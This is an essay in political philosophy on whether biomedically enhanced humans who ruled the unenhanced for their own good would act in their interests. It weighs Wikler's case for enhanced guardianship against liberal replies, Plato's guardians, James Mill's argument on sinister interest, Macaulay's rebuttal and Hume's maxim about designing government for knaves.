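# Would enhanced beings who ruled others for their own good act in their interests?

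## What it means to rule others for their own good

In political theory, a guardian is a person or group that controls others and claims to do so for their good. The idea goes back to ancient Athens, and philosophers who write about human enhancement have revived it. They suppose that drugs, genetic changes or devices raise the abilities of some people (the enhanced) far above today's norm and leave everyone else (the unenhanced) as they are. The enhanced then decide which contracts the unenhanced may sign, where they may go and whether they may vote, and claim to do this for the benefit of the unenhanced.

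The philosopher Daniel Wikler tentatively concluded that the enhanced might in some circumstances have a duty to rule others for their own good, according to Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) in *Human Enhancement Ethics*. In *Future Incompetence*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) asks anyone attracted to this conclusion: if you think your superior mind justifies running other people's lives, would you let people with greatly enhanced minds run yours?

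The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, called rule by guardians the major rival to democratic ideas. The guardians he describes promise to give everybody's good the same weight as their own, and deny only that ordinary people are competent to govern. In return they ask for exclusive authority and freedom from accountability. Accountability is the power of the ruled, or of someone acting for them, to remove, punish or overrule a ruler. Voters hold that power over a legislature, and a court may exercise it on behalf of a child, but the hard case is a guardian whom nobody can remove, punish or overrule.

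### Paternalism, the common good and exploitation

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin sets three conditions for paternalism: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes the interference will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. A doctor who keeps a diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress meets all three conditions, as does a state that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own sake.

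This definition depends on the ruler's reason for acting. A guardian still acts paternalistically if her policy ruins the people she meant to help. Enriching subjects by accident, as a conqueror's roads might, is not paternalism. Outsiders can see a restriction but not the reason for it, so they cannot tell from the restriction alone whether it is paternalistic. Dworkin himself asks whether the word "only" is too strong, since someone who interferes may have several reasons at once. A government that cares about both its subjects and its tax revenue would fail the condition as written. A looser reading fits the dispute over guardians better, requiring that concern for the ruled be a real reason and strong enough to prevail when it conflicts with the ruler's own advantage.

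Ruling the unenhanced for their own good requires that they themselves benefit, which ruling for the common good does not. A state that stops a factory from polluting the air protects the neighbours, but the owner may only lose by it. Guardians usually promise to serve the general good, and a ruler could keep that promise, at least if the general good is measured by total benefit, while leaving a whole minority worse off. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* sets out a claim that does not require the people excluded from power to benefit at all. Beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might have the right to set up political arrangements in which ordinary humans could not take part, much as adults now run institutions that are closed to children.

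Rulers who exploit people can use the same methods as rulers who care for them, and can describe their rule in the same words. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*, a paper about a legislative project in Chile, mentions the fear of an elite with enhanced minds that controls and exploits people of normal or reduced ability. A curfew or a ban on owning land could serve such an elite as easily as it could serve a guardian. The difference between them shows when the ruler must give something up for the good of the ruled.

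### What enhancement means, and how far it has got

An enhancement is a biomedical or technological change that raises a capacity above the normal human level, though bioethicists usually consider only biomedical changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives the standard meaning as an intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. The same ankle-strengthening surgery can therefore treat an injured cyclist or enhance a healthy one who wants to win races. Bostrom and Savulescu warn that if the word also covers shoes, notepads and literacy, it no longer identifies a distinct subject for ethics. For the problem of guardians, the method of enhancement matters less than the size of the gap in capacity it creates between people.

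Cognitive enhancement raises memory, reasoning, attention or another intellectual capacity. Moral enhancement deliberately changes people's dispositions, such as altruism (the willingness to make a sacrifice to benefit someone else) or a sense of justice, and is meant to make them act better. Philosophers disagree about what "better" would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes an example from the philosopher Mark Rowlands. A follower of Kant would want to strengthen the capacity to examine one's motives and act on principle, a follower of Aristotle would want practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume would want empathy. These enhancements might produce quite different rulers. One with more empathy might relent when a subject pleads with her, while one with a stricter sense of principle would not. Cognitive enhancement, as defined, need not change any of these dispositions,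 so a group could have a great deal of it and no moral enhancement.

Present methods of enhancement fall far short of those in the philosophers' scenarios. Bostrom and Savulescu wrote in 2008 of drugs and interventions that enhance some aspects of some capacities in some individuals, some of the time. Their example of a minor enhancement is a pill that temporarily makes a student 10 or 20 per cent better at memorising facts for an examination. Wikler's scenario needs a population as far above today's normally intelligent adult as that adult is above someone whom the law treats as mentally incompetent. According to the encyclopedia entry as revised in 2025, specific biomedical interventions can at most make some kinds of act more likely and others less likely, and will never improve a person's character as a whole, because character does not reduce to brains and genes. Since nobody can yet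 observe enhanced rulers, the evidence has to come from differences among existing people, from modest interventions, and from ordinary humans who have held great power over others.

### Knowledge, motive and right

Arguments about guardians often fail to separate three questions: whether the rulers know what is good for the ruled, whether they want it, and whether they have the right to impose it.

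Political theorists have long treated rulers' knowledge and rulers' motives as separate questions. Dahl points out that advocates of guardianship must show both that the rulers know better than others which ends to pursue and how to reach them, and that they are so devoted to the public good that everyone else can safely give them sovereign power. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl used the old word "virtue" for the ability and the will to pursue the public good. Watson, in *On the Legitimacy of Democratic Government*, likewise lists the disposition to govern well separately from knowledge of the right aims and skill in reaching them. The same division appears in the reasons that John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, gave against coercing people for their own good. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* reduces these reasons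 to the danger that a state may abuse its power in the name of protecting its citizens, which is a failure of motive, and the danger that it may mistake what is good for them, which is a failure of knowledge.

Knowing what is good for people takes more than technical expertise. Dahl argues that almost every important policy involves choosing between conflicting ends. Preserving a wilderness may put miners and timber workers out of work, and evidence alone can't settle how much of one to give up for the other. The means are uncertain too, and he doubts that anyone could assemble a group of experts with definite answers. Dahl was thinking of ordinary humans. A far more capable being could presumably predict much better how closing a mine would affect the nearby town, but it is less clear that better predictions would settle how much wilderness to give up to save jobs.

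Dworkin makes a related distinction between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist corrects mistakes about facts, and so would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he believed he would float to the ground. A strong paternalist also corrects what he sees as mistaken values, and so would stop a man who wanted to jump because he thought it important to be spontaneous. Rulers who merely predict better than their subjects have at most a case for weak paternalism, because strong paternalism would require them to know better than their subjects what is worth wanting.

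Even if enhanced beings know what is good for others, they may use that knowledge only to benefit themselves. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that the person most skilled at preventing a disease is also the best able to cause one, and that someone good at keeping a thing safe is also good at stealing it. Similarly, a physician can use knowledge of the body to cure or to poison, and something other than that knowledge determines which. These examples show that understanding the good of others does not guarantee pursuing it. Whether people who understand it tend to pursue it is a matter for evidence.

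Even if enhanced rulers knew what was good for others and wanted to bring it about, the question would remain whether they had the right to rule them. Dahl observes that you may have excellent reasons to follow your doctor's recommendation without giving the doctor the power to decide whether you undergo the treatment. More is at stake with government, because it enforces its decisions with prison and sometimes with death. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future (2023)* argues against Wikler that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but does not authorise the enhanced to do the same to people of normal ability.

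Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, disputes that these considerations favour democracy. The paper criticises three arguments it attributes to Dahl: that the people are as competent in moral matters as any elite, that an elite which knew the moral truth would not act on it without popular control, and that only the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko concludes that governing requires virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is hard to deny, but it provides no way to find such people and no assurance that they will stay virtuous once nobody can dismiss them.

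Whether enhanced rulers would act in the interests of the people they rule depends mainly on their motives, though they would also need enough knowledge to act on those motives effectively. A ruler could do people a great deal of good without having any right to rule them.

### Interests, and the comparison with self-rule

"The interests of the ruled" has at least three meanings, and whether a helmet law serves a rider's interests can depend on which one is used. If his interests are his welfare, meaning health, income, long life and freedom from misery, the law serves them whenever it makes a bad injury less likely and burdens him little. If they are his informed wishes, meaning what he would want if he understood the facts, the answer depends on the rider. The law serves the wishes of a rider who cares most about safety and has misjudged the risk, but defeats those of a rider who knows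 the risk exactly and still prefers to ride without a helmet. If freedom is itself among his interests, requiring a helmet always involves some loss of freedom, which the added safety may or may not outweigh. Dworkin notes that if only goods such as health and income count, one could find out by observation whether paternalism leaves people better off, but the question becomes partly moral if deciding for oneself also counts.

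On any of these meanings, a ruler who improves people's lives still serves them badly if they would have done better ruling themselves. Self-rule is not a very high standard. Dahl grants that adults misjudge their own interests and that most people come to regret some of their decisions. But he also cites an old adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top", and a self-governing population could consult enhanced doctors, engineers and economists while keeping the final decision. Guardianship would then deserve credit only for the good that compulsion achieved beyond what advice alone would have. If the enhanced offered their knowledge only on condition that they rule, that would be some evidence about their motives.

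In an invented example, the welfare of the ruled is 60 under self-rule, 75 under guardians who care about them and 30 under guardians who do not. Guardianship then has the better expected result only if the chance of getting caring guardians is above two in three. If good advice raises welfare under self-rule to 70, that chance has to be above eight in nine. This calculation leaves out how hard it would be to correct a bad choice. Dahl asks how anyone would remove abusive guardians, and who would choose their successors.

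People who would trust more capable guardians think that greater understanding, perhaps together with deliberately improved dispositions, would lead the enhanced to look after the unenhanced better than the unenhanced look after themselves. Sceptics about power think that rulers whom nobody can remove come to serve themselves, however able and well-meaning they were at the start. Other critics grant the good intentions but think such rulers could still fail their subjects, by misjudging what those subjects want or by taking from them something that no benefit replaces. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts: whether more intelligent people are more willing to make sacrifices for others, including strangers; whether any intervention can make people benevolent in a way that lasts once they hold power; how earlier rulers who claimed to be guardians treated the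 people in their charge; and how their conduct changed when those people gained the means to punish or dismiss them.

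## The case for trusting more capable guardians

Most people accept that some adults may run parts of other adults' lives. For example, a court can take control of the savings of a man with advanced dementia to stop him from giving them to a swindler, and few would call this tyranny. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Daniel Wikler extended this practice to a world in which today's normal adults could no longer cope.

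### Wikler's argument

Wikler does not assume that people are equally clever. As Bostrom and Savulescu explain, he separates the factual claim that people have equal capacities, which is false, from the moral claim that all competent people should have the same civic status, which might well be true. The difficulty lies in who counts as competent. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Societies restrict the liberties of adults they judge mentally incompetent. They may stop them from voting or making certain financial decisions, and may limit where they go. Hardly anyone disputes that this is sometimes right.
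2. Whether an adult is competent depends partly on how demanding his surroundings are. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm and fail in a city.
3. The majority arranges society to suit itself, and the less able have no absolute right to surroundings they can manage.
4. A majority with greatly enhanced minds would arrange society to suit enhanced minds.
5. Today's normal adult would be incompetent in that society, so the reasons that now justify restricting incompetent adults would apply to him.
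6. The enhanced would therefore have the right to restrict his liberties for his own good, and might have a duty to do so.

The argument relies heavily on a contrast between farm and city. In passages that Hanson reproduces, Wikler observes that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities often don't seem slow to themselves as long as they stay on the farm, or at least on certain farms, but seem slow as soon as they move to the city. Their minds haven't changed. A farm worker who knows his neighbours and repeats the same tasks every season may never need to read a lease, but in a city he could lose his home over one badly chosen loan.

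Unenhanced adults might be unable to look after themselves in a city of enhanced people. Suppose that ordinary contracts there have thousands of interacting clauses, and that patients mix their own medicines each morning after working out what their blood chemistry requires. Enhanced adults find this no harder than shopping. An unenhanced adult would soon lose her money or poison herself, even though she had managed her life well in the city where she grew up.

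The enhanced could have a right to protect the unenhanced without having a duty to. But most of us would blame a town that let a confused man wander into traffic, and would blame it more if it had built the road past his door. The enhanced would likewise have created the dangers the unenhanced face, which strengthens their duty to protect them. They might also meet that duty by keeping those dangers away from the unenhanced instead of ruling them.

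According to Robert Streiffer's (2010) review of *Human Enhancement*, Wikler concludes that normal adults who insisted on self-determination might well be unfair to the more intelligent because of the burdens this would place on them. If normal adults could demand a world simple enough for them to manage, the enhanced might have to give up much of what enhancement had made possible. Societies today keep mortgages and motorways even though some people can't use them safely, but they also pay for ramps, plain-language forms and supervised housing. How much the able owe the less able is a matter of degree, and Wikler's conclusion is persuasive only if the burden of accommodating normal adults would be very high.

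The argument also relies on the rulers' good intentions. Wikler asks whether people made or engineered to be clever would have the right to take away the rights of everyone else, "presumably with a humanitarian intent", and answers yes. His model is the humane regime, which leaves incompetent people as much free choice as it can while protecting them and others from serious harm. The comparison fails without humane intent, because nobody has the right to rob a man just because he has dementia. Wikler therefore concludes that the enhanced may rule if they would act as humane guardians do, and he takes for granted that they would.

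This assumption fits awkwardly with the claim that the majority arranges society to suit itself. Both can be true, since many societies build cities to suit people without disabilities and also pay for the care of those who cannot live in them unaided. But the enhanced would have to care enough about the unenhanced to treat them well as wards, after caring too little to build a city where the unenhanced could manage without guardians.

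### Two views of competence

On the threshold view, everyone whose abilities reach a certain level has full civic status, and ability above that level makes no difference. On the relative view, a person's civic status depends on how her abilities compare with other people's. Today much the same people can have full status under either view, so lawmakers seldom have to choose between them, but they would have to choose if some people were enhanced.

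Suppose, on an invented scale, that today's typical adult scores 100 for practical reasoning, and that handling money, traffic and medicines takes a score of 70. On a threshold view, the line for full status might be 70. On a relative view, it might be 70 per cent of the typical score, which today is also 70. If most people then enhance themselves to 200, the relative line rises to 140, and a woman who scores 100 loses her full status even if she handles her affairs as well as before. The threshold stays at 70 as long as money, traffic and medicines work as they used to.

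Normal adults therefore look much safer on the threshold view. Yet Streiffer reports that Wikler finds no secure foundation for their right to self-determination on either view. If the threshold is whatever ability people need to get by, the majority can raise it by making everyday tasks more demanding. Once understanding contracts and using medicines requires a score of 140, the woman with 100 falls below the threshold even though she hasn't changed.

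The choice between the views still matters because it determines what could restore her freedom. On the relative view, only a smaller gap in ability would help. On the threshold view, she could also regain her status if someone made her surroundings easier, perhaps by keeping one district as it used to be.

The relative view also has trouble explaining how a guardian would benefit someone who is already competent. A woman who manages her money well does not need protection merely because her neighbours are cleverer. If they could take over because they would manage it better, then today's best investors could take charge of everyone else's savings, which almost nobody accepts. Wikler's case is more convincing on the threshold view, where the unenhanced need guardians because they would otherwise come to real harm.

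Competence can also vary from one decision to another. People who assess patients often ask for more evidence of competence for dangerous decisions than for minor ones. By this standard, an unenhanced adult might be incompetent to sign an enhanced contract but still competent to choose her friends, her religion and her home. Wikler's reasoning would then justify letting guardians control her contracts, but it would justify taking away her vote only if she could no longer understand what the election was about.

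### Suspicion of self-appointed guardians

Wikler expects his readers to recoil, and asks whether we should always be suspicious of people who take control of others and claim to mean well, or whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet". Readers may feel no unease when the law restricts someone with an intellectual disability but a great deal when the same reasoning applies to them, and the only reason could be that they now stand to lose.

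Hanson poses a similar test by asking whether paternalists would accept rule by greatly enhanced minds. A paternalist who says yes is at least consistent, but one who says no has to find a relevant difference between herself and the people she wants to control. She may say she can run her own life, but many people under guardianship say that too, and by the standards of the enhanced she would be as mistaken as she thinks those people are.

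Someone who would control others for their own good but objects to being ruled by the enhanced might do better to argue that rulers know more about their own intentions than the people they rule do. She knows something about her own motives, even if she flatters herself, while those under her control have to take her word for them. She can therefore reasonably be less certain of the enhanced than of herself. But people now under guardianship could say the same about her. Consistency does not oblige anyone to welcome rule by the enhanced, since one could instead become more suspicious of existing guardians.

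Suspicion and self-interest often go together, though Wikler's question also makes them sound like alternatives. Shoes that hurt may be too small, and the wearer is usually the first to know. Someone who loses her freedom is biased about whether the loss was necessary, but she also has evidence her guardian lacks about how much it harms her.

Hanson gives a more general reason for caution in his chapter of *Human Enhancement*. As Bostrom and Savulescu summarise it, people are often overconfident about morality and deceive themselves about how well reason supports their convictions. That counts against anyone eager to rule others for their own good. But Hanson is mainly criticising people today who want to regulate their distant descendants, who will know much that we do not and may care more about the truth. If he is right, normal adults should also hesitate before dismissing the moral judgement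 of the enhanced.

### The reply from classical liberalism

Classical liberals hold that competent adults may live as they choose provided they do not harm others. Michael Gentzel's reply to Wikler in *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* relies on this tradition, which permits paternalism towards incompetent people but not towards normal adults. On this view, being able to make better decisions does not give someone the right to make them for a competent adult, just as a chess master has no right to choose a club player's moves.

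This is a good answer to the relative view, on which people lose their liberty simply because others have overtaken them. It is less effective against a competence threshold that rises with the demands of society. Wikler claims that normal adults in an enhanced society would no longer be competent. If he is right, the liberal permission to restrict incompetent people would cover them, and they would lose Gentzel's protection just when they needed it. Gentzel's conclusion therefore requires a standard of competence that does not change with society.

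Liberals could say that an adult is competent if she can weigh reasons, form plans and learn from her mistakes. The farm worker who moves to the city keeps these abilities. This standard would explain why it seems wrong for someone to forfeit her rights because other people redesigned her town. But many adults with mild intellectual disabilities also meet it. A liberal who relied on it to protect normal adults from the enhanced would probably have to oppose some of the restrictions that societies now impose on people with these disabilities, including some that Wikler treats as uncontroversial.

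The political philosopher David Estlund points out that considerations of competence limit a person's right against paternalism, even if that right rests on a kind of sovereignty over her own life rather than on the good results of respecting it. Normal adults who appealed to this right against enhanced rulers would still have to show that they were competent to run their own lives.

If liberals settled on a fixed standard and the unenhanced met it, the unenhanced would be free to live in a city that might kill them. Liberals could still offer them clear warnings, free advisers or simplified contracts, but whether that was enough would depend on the danger. Good advice would be a better remedy than a guardian if the unenhanced mostly made bad bargains, but if one in ten of them died every year despite the warnings, leaving them free would look like neglect. Gentzel's reply is strongest when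 the gap between the groups is moderate, and it becomes harder to defend as the danger grows.

Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines a decent liberal state in which genetic enhancements are safe, affordable and open to everyone, but many people refuse them because they distrust governments, companies and scientists. The refusers and their descendants gradually fall behind in health, work and income. Bognar argues that they should keep equal legal and political rights as long as they can take part in social and political life. He adds that a state that treated them as incompetent for refusing would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon become coercive.

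Wikler could accept nearly all of this, since he expects a society in which the unenhanced are no longer able to take part. But Bognar's example includes people who choose to remain unenhanced while they are still competent by anyone's standards. They could also choose what happens later, for instance by naming someone they trust to manage their affairs if they can no longer take part in society. This arrangement would not be paternalism because they would have consented to it, though their children would not have.

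### Plato's guardians and the shepherd

In the *Republic*, Plato proposes selecting and training guardians so that they will want what is best for the city. Socrates describes an ideal city whose founders watch possible rulers from childhood, test them with fear, pleasure and deception, and keep those who still believe they must do what is best for the city. The chosen children learn music, carefully censored stories and gymnastics, and the ablest go on to years of mathematics and philosophy. They do not take their turn at ruling until they are fifty.

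Plato also tries to remove the guardians' temptation to exploit the city by giving them much less to gain from it. They own no land, houses, gold or silver. They receive just enough provisions for the year and eat together like soldiers in a camp. They have no private families, and no parent knows which child is his own, so guardians can't favor their own heirs.

Plato thinks that intellect itself also helps. He says that when someone strongly desires learning, their other desires weaken, like a stream diverted into another channel. This offers a reason, missing from Wikler's argument, why a superior mind might be less inclined to exploit other people. Plato evidently did not think it was enough, since he did not let philosophers keep their money.

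Plato's precautions leave gaps. A guardian without property can still love honour or enjoy command, and it is unclear who would enforce the ban on property against the people who hold the weapons. Plato saw the danger, comparing the city's soldiers to sheepdogs and saying that nothing could be more shameful for a shepherd than to raise dogs that attack the flock like wolves. Later in the dialogue, even the ideal city decays. The guardians make mistakes in breeding their successors, and the inferior rulers who result divide up the land and houses and enslave the people whom earlier guardians protected as free friends.

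Plato's best-known argument that rulers serve the ruled comes earlier, in a quarrel between Socrates and Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who says justice is whatever benefits the stronger. Socrates replies that a doctor, strictly speaking, is someone who heals the sick. Doctors also earn fees, but earning money is a different skill from healing. In the same way, he argues, a true ruler considers the good of his subjects rather than his own.

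Thrasymachus answers that shepherds fatten their sheep for their masters' benefit or their own, and that real rulers see their subjects the same way. Socrates objects that the shepherd's art, as such, is concerned only with the good of the flock. In his view, a shepherd who is thinking of eating the sheep is acting as a diner, and one who is thinking of selling them is acting as a trader.

Socrates wins this exchange through his definition of a ruler. The definition gives us a standard for criticising rulers, much as the idea of a good doctor lets us criticise one who overcharges and neglects her patients. But Thrasymachus was talking about the people who actually hold power, and Socrates has not shown that any of them meet the standard. The sheep are no safer if we say that a man who slaughters them is not, strictly speaking, a shepherd. The example also shows why it is hard to judge guardians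 by their behaviour. For most of a sheep's life, a shepherd who loves his flock and one who means to sell it for meat both find pasture, treat disease and drive off wolves.

Still, the comparison with doctors has some force. People who spend years learning to heal often come to care about their patients for more than the fee, and long training in government might have a similar effect, although doctors also answer to courts and licensing boards. Socrates adds that good people do not want to rule, and agree to mainly to avoid being ruled by someone worse. Enhanced beings might well have more interesting things to do than supervise the unenhanced, so reluctant rulers could be common among them. Reluctance would protect the unenhanced from rulers who crave power, but reluctant rulers might still neglect them.

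### Reasons to expect goodwill

Supporters of guardianship can also argue that the enhanced would be kind without having to live in barracks as Plato's guardians do. One reason is that they would have to give up very little. Suppose there are nine enhanced people for every unenhanced person, and a good life for the unenhanced person takes 5 units of output a year. If each of the nine produces 6 units a year, they must give up about 9 per cent of their output to provide it. If each produces 60, the share falls to just under 1 per cent, so even quite weak altruism would be enough.

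Rulers who cared nothing for the unenhanced would not give up even 1 per cent of their resources to look after them, and might want the land the unenhanced lived on for something else. Abundance also weakens the case for taking control. If the enhanced have ample resources to look after everyone, they can probably also keep part of the world simple enough for normal adults to run their own lives there, and Wikler's worry about unfair burdens loses much of its force.

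The unenhanced also wouldn't need guardians to share in the wealth. Thomas Douglas, in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, reports the philosopher Allen Buchanan's prediction that enhancement would make people more productive, and so benefit the unenhanced through lower prices, faster scientific progress and better protection against pandemics and climate change. Bognar expects similar gains in a society where the unenhanced keep all their civil liberties. These benefits would come from living alongside more capable people, not from being ruled by them.

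The enhanced might also be kinder from birth. A contributor to Econlib, an economics website, argues that kindness is one of the main things parents try to instil in their children, so parents who could design their children would give them more sympathy. This would partly replace Plato's selection, without the need for officials. But parents also want their children to succeed, and may care more that they are kind to friends and relatives than to strangers. Douglas imagines a ruthless businessman who takes drugs to suppress his altruism because being altruistic makes him less efficient.

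Another reason for hope is that much cruelty rests on mistakes. People burned women as witches because they thought witches caused disease and ruined harvests. Well into the twentieth century, surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed babies could hardly feel pain. Rulers who understood more would make fewer such errors. They might also find it harder to deceive themselves. Hanson discusses enhancements in his chapter that would make minds more transparent. If the ruled, or someone they trusted, could look into a guardian's mind, they would not have to take her good intentions on faith.

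Bostrom goes further in *Human Genetic Enhancements*. He suggests that we can imagine love stronger and purer than any human has yet felt, and that greater capacities might lead us to discover values far higher than those we can now realise. This would not necessarily benefit the unenhanced. Rulers who had discovered higher values might care more deeply about ordinary people, or might decide that lives without those values mattered less. Douglas notes that the enhanced could become too different from everyone else to empathise with them. Greater knowledge prevents cruelty that comes from error, but it does much less to prevent cruelty that benefits those who commit it. Studies of existing humans can help to show whether more intelligent people are more willing to make sacrifices for others.

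Supporters can also point out that over the past few centuries, as people in many countries grew richer and better educated, their governments abolished slavery, gave women the vote and passed laws against cruelty to animals. If this trend reflects greater wealth and understanding, enhanced rulers should continue it by extending their concern to the unenhanced. But enslaved people also revolted and escaped, and women organised, marched and went to prison. If their resistance was the main cause of the trend, history gives much less reason to expect kindness from rulers whom the unenhanced could neither threaten nor replace.

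## The case that unchecked rulers serve themselves

Thrasymachus compared rulers to shepherds who fatten sheep for the table, but he did not explain why a ruler could not be kinder. The Scottish philosopher James Mill, father of John Stuart Mill, tried to prove that anyone with power over others will use it for himself unless something stops him. He made the argument in *Government*, an Encyclopædia Britannica article of the 1820s that became known as the "Essay on Government". His proof starts from what people want, so if it works, it should apply to enhanced beings as much as to anyone else.

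### James Mill's deduction

Mill argues that because good things are scarce and most take work to produce, anyone strong enough has a reason to take them from someone weaker. People set up governments to prevent this, giving a few of their number enough power to protect everybody. But whatever would have tempted those few to rob their neighbours still tempts them as rulers, and they now have far better means of doing it. Mill says that calling a man a king does not change his nature. If we could trust him to leave his subjects' goods alone, we could trust people in general to leave one another's goods alone, and nobody would have needed a government.

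Mill considers the obvious objection that one king, or a few hundred nobles, can enjoy only so much, so they might take what they want and then protect the rest. He answers that rulers want obedience as well as goods, because other people's actions are the means to almost everything a person can enjoy, and nobody settles for partial obedience if he can get more. Rulers can obtain obedience with rewards or with fear. The rewards have to come from somebody, so rulers who want unlimited obedience need unlimited plunder. Fear works only if punishment follows every lapse, and since people often fail to do exactly what a ruler wants, he will punish them constantly. Mill concludes that unchecked rulers would leave everyone except their own helpers with the bare means of subsistence and keep them in intense terror.

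Mill's evidence is the slave plantations of the West Indies. He took the English gentleman as a favourable specimen of knowledge and humanity, and pointed out that English gentlemen who owned slaves there treated them with a cruelty that horrified people at home. This counts against the idea that enhancement would produce kind masters, because education and refinement evidently did not restrain the planters. It is much weaker as proof of a universal law, because the planters had acquired people to profit from forced labour, and someone who came to power for another reason might behave differently.

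Mill also concedes that there would be a limit to what a king took if he had no more to fear from his subjects than a shepherd has from his sheep, and could get no more obedience by being harsh. In his view, rulers resort to terror because human subjects can resist. Greatly enhanced rulers might be so secure that terror would gain them nothing. That would remove Mill's main reason for expecting cruelty, but such rulers could still exploit their subjects, as shepherds raise sheep for meat.

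### Sinister interest

Mill took the phrase "sinister interest", his term for what sets rulers against the ruled, from his friend Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism. Bentham called an interest sinister when a person could advance it only by harming the community, whether or not the person was wicked. Lawyers were one of his favourite examples. Those who lived on fees earned more when lawsuits were slow and the law was hard to understand, so he expected them to oppose any reform that made justice quick and cheap.

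Mill argues that a community cannot have a sinister interest against itself. It may act foolishly, but it does not set out to make itself miserable. He therefore wanted the community to elect representatives for short terms, so that anyone who passed an oppressive law would soon have to live under it as an ordinary citizen.

To critics who said that ordinary people did not understand their own interests, Mill replied that self-rule would still be the lesser evil. People who do harm by mistake will sometimes do good by accident, and they can learn. Those who profit from doing harm will continue as long as they have the power to do it and still profit. Mill would therefore choose rule by the unenhanced, who have the right interest, even though the enhanced would know more. His choice assumes that knowledge can spread. That was a reasonable hope for British voters in the 1820s, but if the gap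 in ability were as wide as Wikler imagines, teaching might never close it, and some of the mistakes of the unenhanced could not be cured either.

Mill made an exception to his argument for women. He thought a state could deny them the vote without harming them, because their interests were bound up with those of their fathers or husbands. Any guardian could likewise claim that the interests of the people in her charge are bound up with her own.

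### Macaulay's reply

In March 1829 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay published an attack on Mill's article in the *Edinburgh Review*, later collected in his *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. He appealed first to history. Hundreds of absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and Macaulay doubted that even one had reduced all his subjects, apart from ministers and soldiers, to bare subsistence. Mill had admitted that the Danes were as well governed under an absolute king as any people in Europe. Mill inferred from such cases that experience was divided and that one must reason from human nature instead. Macaulay answered that if a theory implies that every absolute king governs badly, and one of them governs well, the theory is wrong.

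Macaulay thought Mill had considered only half of human nature. People also want others to think well of them, and some even care what posterity will say. To show that deductions from a single motive are worth little, Macaulay built a rival argument on Mill's claim, in another essay, that hardly anyone can bear the intense disapproval of other people. No ruler will do what gives him pain. His subjects' disapproval gives him pain, and they disapprove of whatever hurts them. Therefore no ruler will ever hurt his subjects. This conclusion is absurd, though the reasoning is as tight as Mill's. Which motive prevails depends on how strong each one is, and Macaulay thought nobody could predict even a close friend's choice without knowing how much money was on offer and how much disgrace would come with it.

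He also pointed out that Mill used "self-interest" in two senses. In one, it means only that people do what they choose to do. Everyone then acts from self-interest, even a man who risks his life to save an enemy, so we can infer nothing about how rulers will behave. We can infer a good deal about rulers if self-interest means the pursuit of wealth and power, but not everyone is self-interested in that sense.

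Macaulay was scathing about Mill's remark on women. Over most of the world, he wrote, men had treated women as servants, playthings and captives, so the interests of men and women were plainly not the same. Husbands who treated their wives well did so because they enjoyed being loved and feared their neighbours' disapproval. But if those feelings can protect a wife, he argued, similar feelings in a king can give his subjects at least some protection. The comparison is less reassuring than Macaulay supposed. In 1829 an English woman lost control of most of her property when she married, and Parliament kept this law even though many of its members presumably loved their wives.

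### Designing for knaves

Macaulay's criticism refutes Mill's proof, but Mill's defenders could still defend a weaker claim. The *Westminster Review* soon published a reply, which Macaulay believed Bentham had written. It argued that men generally, though not always, use power as badly as they dare. It granted that kindly slave drivers might exist, but said that relying on them would be like hiring wolves as nurses because a wolf once raised Romulus and Remus. It also argued that the king of Denmark behaved well because the people who had made him absolute could turn against him.

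Macaulay largely agreed with that last point. He had asked why, if Mill's theory were true, elected representatives did not vote to stay in office for life. He answered that they fear resistance and feel shame, and that both also restrain kings, though less strongly. A ruler fears resistance only from people who can resist, and feels shame only before people whose opinion matters to her. An enhanced ruler could care what the unenhanced thought of her even if they were too weak to resist, since, as Macaulay noticed, people care about the judgement of posterity, which cannot harm them. But she might care a great deal about her reputation among the enhanced and hardly at all about her reputation among the unenhanced.

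In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that shame is a weak restraint on people who act as a group. He wrote that a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for anything that helps it, and soon learns to despise everyone else's complaints. He will also do things for his party that he would not do for himself alone. Hume therefore accepted the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave who cares only for his private interest. He found it odd that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", but he thought that people who relied on their rulers' goodwill had no security at all.

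The maxim no longer seems odd if we treat it as a precaution. Bankers lock their vaults without believing that most of their customers are thieves. The case for precaution is especially strong when power passes down a long line of rulers. If each of ten successive rulers independently has a 90 per cent chance of being decent, the chance that all ten are decent is only about 35 per cent. But checks also slow down good rulers, and they might not be worth having where one bad ruler could do little lasting damage.

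Hume thought that the private interests of a group's members can keep it from taking all the power it could. In his time the House of Commons controlled the supply of money and could have stripped the king of his remaining powers one by one. He believed it held back because many members hoped for offices that only the king could give. The unenhanced could restrain their rulers in this way only if they, or someone acting for them, had something that individual rulers wanted.

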